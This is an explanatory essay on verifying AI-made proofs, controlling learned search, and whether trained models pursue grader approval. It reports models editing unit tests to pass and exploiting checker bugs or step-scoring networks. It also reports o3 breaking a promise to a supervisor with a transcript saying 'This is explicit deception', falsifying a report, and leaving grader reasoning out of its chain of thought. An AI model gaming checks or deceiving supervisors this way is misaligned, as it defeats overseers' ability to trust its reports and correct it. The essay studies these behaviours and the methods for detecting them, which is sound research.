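The most famous use of this safeguard came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge made the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

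Within a day, volunteers had checked it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed four things:

- Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- Alpöge's code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
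- Several independent checkers accept the proof. They ran on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

The checks didn't require anyone to understand the argument or know how Claude and Alpöge had chosen their steps. They also don't explain the argument, and Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

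### Errors in the checker

The safeguard fails if the checker has a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof used two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The current version of nanoda no longer had its bug, and Lean's developers had a fix for theirs within an hour of receiving a report.

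Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questioned the value of independent checkers because its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account from two days later weakens this objection. It reports that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But these mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show how often a second checker would stop a false proof in ordinary use.

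Two checkers give less protection against a search than against random errors. A random error is unlikely to hit a bug in both, but a search that keeps trying until both accept may find an error that gets past them. Reinforcement learning raises the same worry, because it rewards whatever passes. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. They describe an older Lean bug that let a command report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

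Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, is less worried. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The two views are compatible, since a prover could stumble on a trick and training could then make it use the trick more often, without anything that looks like an attempt to cheat.

Either way, the remedy is a better checker. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that its algorithm never accepts a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still cause errors, so he also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would include both versions, and a month later both accepted the Riemann proof.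 Confidence in a proof made with Claude therefore rests partly on a checker that Claude wrote, although Lean's official kernel verified the proof about that checker.

### Errors in the statement

No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This plausible-looking version is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

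That mistake is fairly harmless, because the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench included a problem with contradictory conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics. Lu and colleagues found a subtler form of this mistake in their physics project, where some definitions left out cases the theorem was supposed to cover.

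Careful people make these mistakes often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that its creators wrote and reviewed by hand. AI audits found errors in 11 of them. In seven more, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection of 3,604 statements had received 511 corrections by October 2026. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 faults that a program could prove, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some variants overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate.

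Provers can help find such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes periodically running AI systems on that larger collection, which either solves a problem or leads someone to revise its statement. The hardest statements to check are those that rest on many new definitions. The Riemann hypothesis needed none, since Mathlib already had the required definitions, but a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

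A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct form is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently corrected it and returned a valid proof. They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In one estimate, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs five. They say the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong.

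### Answers without a checker

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. The next day, the company withdrew three over a single sign error, Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. Including code doesn't ensure that a paper's main theorem has been checked, because the code may not state that theorem. According to Xena, this was true of about 38 of the 290 results that came with code.

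Outside mathematics, a system can usually check its answers only partially, such as by running a set of tests on a program, or not at all. Poor control can then leave mistakes in the answer as well as waste time.

### Running two searches side by side

A learned search can be incomplete even if every step is sound, but running a complete fixed search alongside it restores completeness. The two searches share the computer's time, as all possible programs do in Levin's universal search.

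Suppose the learned search gets a share a of the computation and the fixed search gets 1 − a. The learned search would take T_L steps alone and the fixed one T_F. After T steps in total, the learned search has run aT of them, so it finishes when aT = T_L, which means T = T_L/a. By the same reasoning, the fixed search finishes when T = T_F/(1 − a). The system stops at whichever comes first:

T = min(T_L/a, T_F/(1 − a))

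If the learned search never succeeds, T_L is infinite and the second term applies. The table compares the case where the learned search succeeds in 1,000 steps with the case where it never succeeds. The fixed search needs 50,000 steps in both cases.

| Share for the learned search | Learned search succeeds | Learned search never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| 0.9 | 1,111 steps | 500,000 steps |
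| 0.99 | 1,010 steps | 5,000,000 steps |

A share of 0.9 slows a successful learned search by only 11%, but the rare failures take many steps. If the learned search fails on one problem in 100, the average is 6,100 steps with a share of 0.9 and 2,980 with an even split. With these step counts, 0.9 would be the best share only if the learned search failed about once in 4,000 problems.

When a learned search and a fixed search run side by side, a step must stand for the same amount of computation in both, since one step that runs a large network may take as long as thousands of ordinary inferences. The system also needs a reliable way to check solutions. Otherwise, the learned search may finish first with a wrong answer and end the run before the fixed search can find a correct one. If the problem has no solution, both searches may run forever.

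Theorem provers that alternate between a network and a conventional heuristic apply the same idea inside a single search. The clauses derived using one are then available to the other, which can help the other or slow it down, so the simple formula no longer holds.

### How much the cost varies

A fixed search usually takes the same steps each time it runs on the same problem. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how small differences in the tokens picked grow into different runs. For example, an agent that happens to open a different file first has different text in its context when it makes its next choice.

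In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another. These models are now fairly old, but *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread in repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on 48 tasks.

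Most of the cost came from input, because the agent rereads its whole history in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 rounds reads about 2.6 million tokens and a run of 100 rounds reads about 10.1 million. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the number of tokens read, although providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Cost was hard to predict. The models' own forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with the true figures was at most 0.39. Human estimates of difficulty weren't a good guide either. Of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

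Some models used many more tokens on problems they failed to solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models can't reliably detect when a task is hopeless. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), however, Claude Opus 4.6 used fewer tokens on failed attempts at the hardest problems (73,900 on average) than at the easiest (101,700), apparently because it gave up on each approach sooner. Giving up sooner saves money, but the model may also abandon problems it could have solved.

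Some inputs make reasoning models use far more tokens than usual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys work that includes increases of about six times and as much as 100 times. The answer may still be correct, so checking answers may not reveal the problem. The amount of work per request can vary much more for a reasoning model than for a fixed search, although some inputs also cause combinatorial explosion in fixed searches.

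### What a hard limit can guarantee

A hard limit on tokens, steps or dollars caps a run's resource use however badly the controller works, but it also stops runs that were about to succeed. When resource use varies as much as Bai and colleagues found, a limit of 1.5 times the amount used by the successful run that used the least could easily cut off another correct run on the same problem.

A limit on total steps also weakens the side-by-side guarantee. In the earlier example, the fixed search needs 50,000 steps. If the limit is 100,000 and the learned search gets a share of 0.9, the fixed search gets only 10,000. An even split gives it just enough.

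Starting again after each cut-off can recover some of the loss. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed in 1,000 steps and the other half loop forever. Without a limit, the system may never finish. With a limit of 1,000 steps and a fresh start each time, it needs two attempts on average, or 2,000 steps. But if a successful attempt takes 1,200 steps, every attempt fails. Doubling the limit after each failure avoids this, and the failed attempts together always use fewer steps than the current limit allows. For example, 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 is less than 8,000. The total number of steps then has no maximum, so a user has to choose between capping it and letting the system continue until it finds a solution.

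### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A generous limit can even make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identified tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. It counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Standard arithmetic benchmarks did not show the effect, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to produce it. The results therefore show that the effect exists, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Bai and colleagues cite this work among findings that extra reasoning can give more weight to distractions and accidental patterns.

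Training can stop longer reasoning from lowering accuracy in at least some cases. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced erratic results. When the reward also covered the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

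More freedom to search can also hurt performance. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let agents take back moves in a set of spatial puzzles. The agents used roughly twice as many tokens, but they tended to use the extra ones on shorter, simpler paths, and the stronger agents did worse.

Newer models still show inverse scaling, though not often in the one broad comparison from late 2026. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on tasks in which agents operate a computer. Raising a model's effort setting from low to high significantly improved five of the ten, made no clear difference to four and harmed one. Models that reasoned more also tended to score lower than the others, with a correlation of about −0.7 between reasoning tokens and success. But comparing different models is a less fair test, since a weak model may reason at length because it is struggling.

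The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort it got stuck in repetitive loops, and 91.9% of its failed rounds reached the 20-step limit. Some of those rounds might have succeeded with more steps, so it would take a test with a higher limit to separate the effect of worse decisions from that of the limit.

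## What a learned controller aims at and whether people can read it

A token limit caps how much computation a controller can use, and a proof checker rejects a false theorem however the controller found it, but people can't tell from either what the controller is trying to achieve. With a fixed algorithm, they can tell from the design. A*, for example, looks for the shortest path because Hart and colleagues wrote it to do that. But training selects networks by their results, and networks with different aims can produce the same results on the training problems.

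### Why training might produce a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through network parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Unlike the training objective, the mesa-objective is not chosen or written by people. The definition depends on how a system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

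Their main argument for expecting learned search is that it copes well with variety. Training can tune a ready-made response for every kind of task, or it can produce a network that works out a response when it meets the task. Suppose there are N kinds of task and each needs a completely different response. Training has a total optimization power of P bits, where each bit halves the range of options. The network applies x bits of its own each time it runs, and building a network that can do this takes f(x) bits of the training. Training then does best with the x that maximises

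(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is the tuning left over for each kind of task, and the second is the network's own search. For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 kinds of task, the best x is 5 and the total is 102.5 bits, hardly more than the 100 from tuning alone. With 50 kinds, the best x is 25 and the total is 32.5 bits, compared with 20 from tuning alone. This is a toy model with many questionable assumptions, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it explains why search is less useful to a network trained on one narrow task than to one trained on many.

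Search is also compact. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training that favours simple networks may produce the procedure even from a single maze. Memory helps too, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a search. But training improves a network by small changes, and most of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it is useful, so the problem of near misses also applies to learning the algorithm itself.

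Hand-written search should make a network less likely to learn search itself, since a network inside Monte Carlo tree search gains less from running its own search. It may also let people train the objective directly, for instance by teaching a network to predict the reward and leaving the search to ordinary code. Hubinger and colleagues add that the learned objective could still be wrong in situations unlike the training data.

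### Why its goal might be the wrong one

Suppose a system learns to navigate mazes by earning a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system might go to the furniture and do so very competently. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not beyond it.

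Usually, far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the data, and some of the wrong ones are easier to use. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which in a loose sense trained people to spread their genes. A child who cared about nothing else would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is harder than avoiding pain. Similarly, training can give a network a proxy that takes less computation to pursue than the real objective.

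Developers use length penalties to discourage long reasoning, and these penalties could affect what a learned controller aims at. According to Hubinger and colleagues, penalising running time should make learned search less likely, because the penalty favours doing more of the work in training. But if a learned search appears anyway, the same penalty favours one whose goal is a proxy that takes little computation to evaluate.

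The argument claims that models learn both to search and to pursue a goal, and these claims need different evidence. It is now clear that models can learn to search. Searchformer and the Countdown models write out their searches, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to backtrack without being shown how. But Countdown questions state the target number, so those searches are weak evidence of a goal learned in training. Evidence for a learned goal has to come from cases where pursuing the intended goal would lead to different actions than pursuing some other goal.

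Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a well-known case in which a video game agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. The agent behaved as if it had the wrong goal, but it is not an example of a mesa-optimizer, because running right requires no search and a simple habit would be enough.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

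The recurrent networks that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban are a good place to look for hidden search because they have no built-in tree or simulator and produce no written reasoning. Their improvement after standing still suggested planning, but this evidence was only behavioral. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses probes and interventions to examine their internals.

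A probe is a small model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. In Sokoban, the fact might be the direction in which the network will later push a box off a particular square. If a probe can predict this several moves ahead, the activations contain information about what will happen later in the level. The probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If boxes cross only 20 of 100 squares, a probe that always predicts "no push" is right 80% of the time without using any information from the activations.

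Even a good probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. An intervention tests whether the network uses it by changing the activations to encode a different route. If the network then follows that route, the encoded plan was helping to choose its moves. The researchers found plans in the networks by combining probes with interventions. They also tracked the internal concepts alongside planning-like behaviour during training, and extended the work to a network without recurrent memory and to a small version of Pac-Man.

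These results support the first of the two claims much better than the second. A network that plans to push a box onto a target might be pursuing the training objective, or something that always accompanied it in training. The probes identify the planned route but not why the network chose it. Finding out why would require levels designed like the maze with blue doors.

### Models that side with the grader

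For language models, the rival goal researchers have studied most closely is a high score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to score well behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the tendency to pursue a high score reward-seeking. They measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

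They change those beliefs by training one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts from a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy is trained on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Each side of the conflict gets about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what the grader and the users like but never how an AI system behaves, so a model can't simply copy behaviour from them.

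Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it in one example and submitted the code that users would prefer. The documents also have to describe two parties in conflict. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

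If R₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the rate when the other party does, the measure is

logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three pairings that included it. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities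 in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on two of the other main tests.

A second experiment tested a more serious conflict than whether to use a list comprehension. The model had to choose between finishing a task and being honest. It had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading each set of documents. The last column gives the gap in log-odds.

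| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. Perhaps the late version already acted as if graders reward finished tasks. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the documents said the grader rewards. The early and late versions differed in the same way in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

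To test how well the method identifies what a model aims at, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests, it measured a slight lean towards the grader in the version trained to please users, perhaps because that training had been the least successful and the original model already favoured the grader.

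They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat at programming tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, this training increased the average difference in the rate of comprehensions between the two sets of documents from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favour. In Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had adopted the cheating more strongly.

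The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and doesn't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The method also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It measures whether the model's choices depend on what it has learned about the grader. This is weaker than finding an objective inside a search, which is what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a learned goal, but it may be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a controller.

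Other researchers hesitate to call this a goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' efforts to score well by unintended means as "still somewhat incoherent". Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would all lead a model to do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

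Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. These measurements could help test arguments about reward-seeking, including the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

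A simple count shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 environments, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough. The boundary was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability required diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor.

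The count applies equally to good general habits, such as checking one's work or doing what the user asked. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these habits only where the grader is wrong. If the grader rewards a hard-coded answer in 2% of environments, a model that follows the user's intention loses reward there that a reward-seeker would get. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but they would not remove existing reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts a perfect grader still gets full reward.

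Hubinger and colleagues expected varied training to encourage learned search, which developers often want. But the variety may also influence what the search aims at, which complicates the case for varied training.

### What people can trace

A programmer can read the code and the queue to find out whether the prover E selected a clause because it was the oldest one waiting or the lightest. Davis's meta-rules are even easier to follow, because they are short statements about when a rule is useful. A learned score in a fixed loop is only partly readable. AlphaZero's search can record how often it tried each move and the average value it found, but it is hard to see why the network valued a position at 0.3, because that value depends on millions of parameters.

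When a language model controls its own reasoning, the main record is its chain of thought, which can show the reasons for a decision more clearly than a probe could. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 considered that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest refusal would fail them. It then wrote that it would promise never to use the editing tool and then use it anyway, adding, "This is explicit deception".

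However, the reasoning text is an incomplete record. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions that suited the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model took such an action without discussing the grader, though some of those actions may have had another cause. Højmark and colleagues also note that even when the text mentions the grader, it often doesn't lead clearly to the final action. They therefore compare what a model does under opposite beliefs instead of relying on its explanation.

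Activations provide a second record alongside the model's text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. This awareness may not affect the answer, so the figure alone doesn't show that the text left out anything important.

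Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. As with the plans in Sokoban, the intervention shows that the network was using what the probe found.

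These figures come from different models and from situations chosen because graders might matter, so none of them measures how often reasoning text is honest in general. But they show that a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the outcome, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

### Reasoning without text

A model could also reason without words. In latent reasoning, it passes a vector of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing a token and reading it back. The Sokoban networks and MCTSnet already work this way. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits. Much more information can therefore pass between steps, but nobody can read it.

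Several methods would still work after the change. A harness could still limit the number of steps and the tools available. Probes and interventions already work on activations, and the contrastive experiment needs only the model's final behaviour. But a probe detects only what someone thought to look for, such as grader awareness, whereas a person reading the o3 transcript could find a broken promise without suspecting one beforehand.

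Latent reasoning would probably have less effect on whether a model learns to search. Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on the network being able to save intermediate results, which it can do in text as well as in vectors.

### Supervising the process instead

If a controller's aims are hard to verify, people could keep control in steps they design. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in 2022, writing for Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, people judge the final result, and training adjusts the whole system to improve it. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and judge each step. Stuhlmüller and Byun say little of this is new, and they credit most of what is new to Paul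 Christiano and Jon Uesato.

The two models that Redwood trained to cheat are a good argument for supervising a model's process. Training rewarded any program that passed the unit tests, without supervising how the models got there, and both models learned to edit the tests. A supervisor who looked at the steps would have seen them change the wrong file. Supervisors can also judge steps when the outcome isn't available. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 today, but a reader can check whether it uses its sources correctly and whether the conclusion follows.

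One objection, made in reply to Ought's post, is that limited human supervision might be better used to specify outcomes well than to build complicated modular processes. If 1,000 runs have 50 steps each and every judgement takes a minute, judging the results takes about 17 hours, while judging the steps takes more than 800. A fixed process may also rule out methods that its designers didn't think of. OpenAI's o3 developed its own way of testing programs and did better than the pipeline built for its predecessor, and DeepSeek gave up on scoring intermediate steps.

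But structure doesn't always lower performance. Meta's fixed control cycle improved the results of three strong models. The comparisons that favour learned control also come mostly from mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the result. Without such a check, a higher score may mean only that the system has become better at satisfying its grader, in which case some loss of measured performance is acceptable. A process-based design is therefore easier to defend for advice on a thirty-year policy than for contest problems.

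Another objection is that a clear process can have opaque parts. A workflow diagram may show one model call that gathers evidence, another that criticises it and a third that writes the conclusion, but the reasoning within each call is as hidden as before. A defender can answer that each call has a small job with readable inputs and outputs, so people can repeat the call, replace the model or compare several answers. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that systems trained on restricted tasks are less likely to become mesa-optimizers, and that many such systems together might replace a single general one.

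That second reply is weaker for today's workflows, because the restriction has to apply during training and most workflows use general-purpose models that have trained on a huge variety of tasks. Giving such a model a narrow job limits what it knows about the case and what it can do, but doesn't change whatever aims it learned.

Training on the steps still relies on a grader, which now judges every step, and a model could learn to write steps that look sound to that grader. DeepSeek's models learned to exploit the network that scored their reasoning. Training on the steps works best where judging a step is much easier than judging the whole result, as when the step is a quotation that someone can compare with its source.

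The contrastive method could test this. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for results and the other for individual steps, and then give both copies the opposing sets of documents about the grader. If process supervision works as its advocates hope, the copy rewarded for steps should side with the grader less often. The documents would have to cover both the grader that scores steps and the one that scores results. Otherwise, that copy might look better only because the documents described a grader it wasn't trained with.
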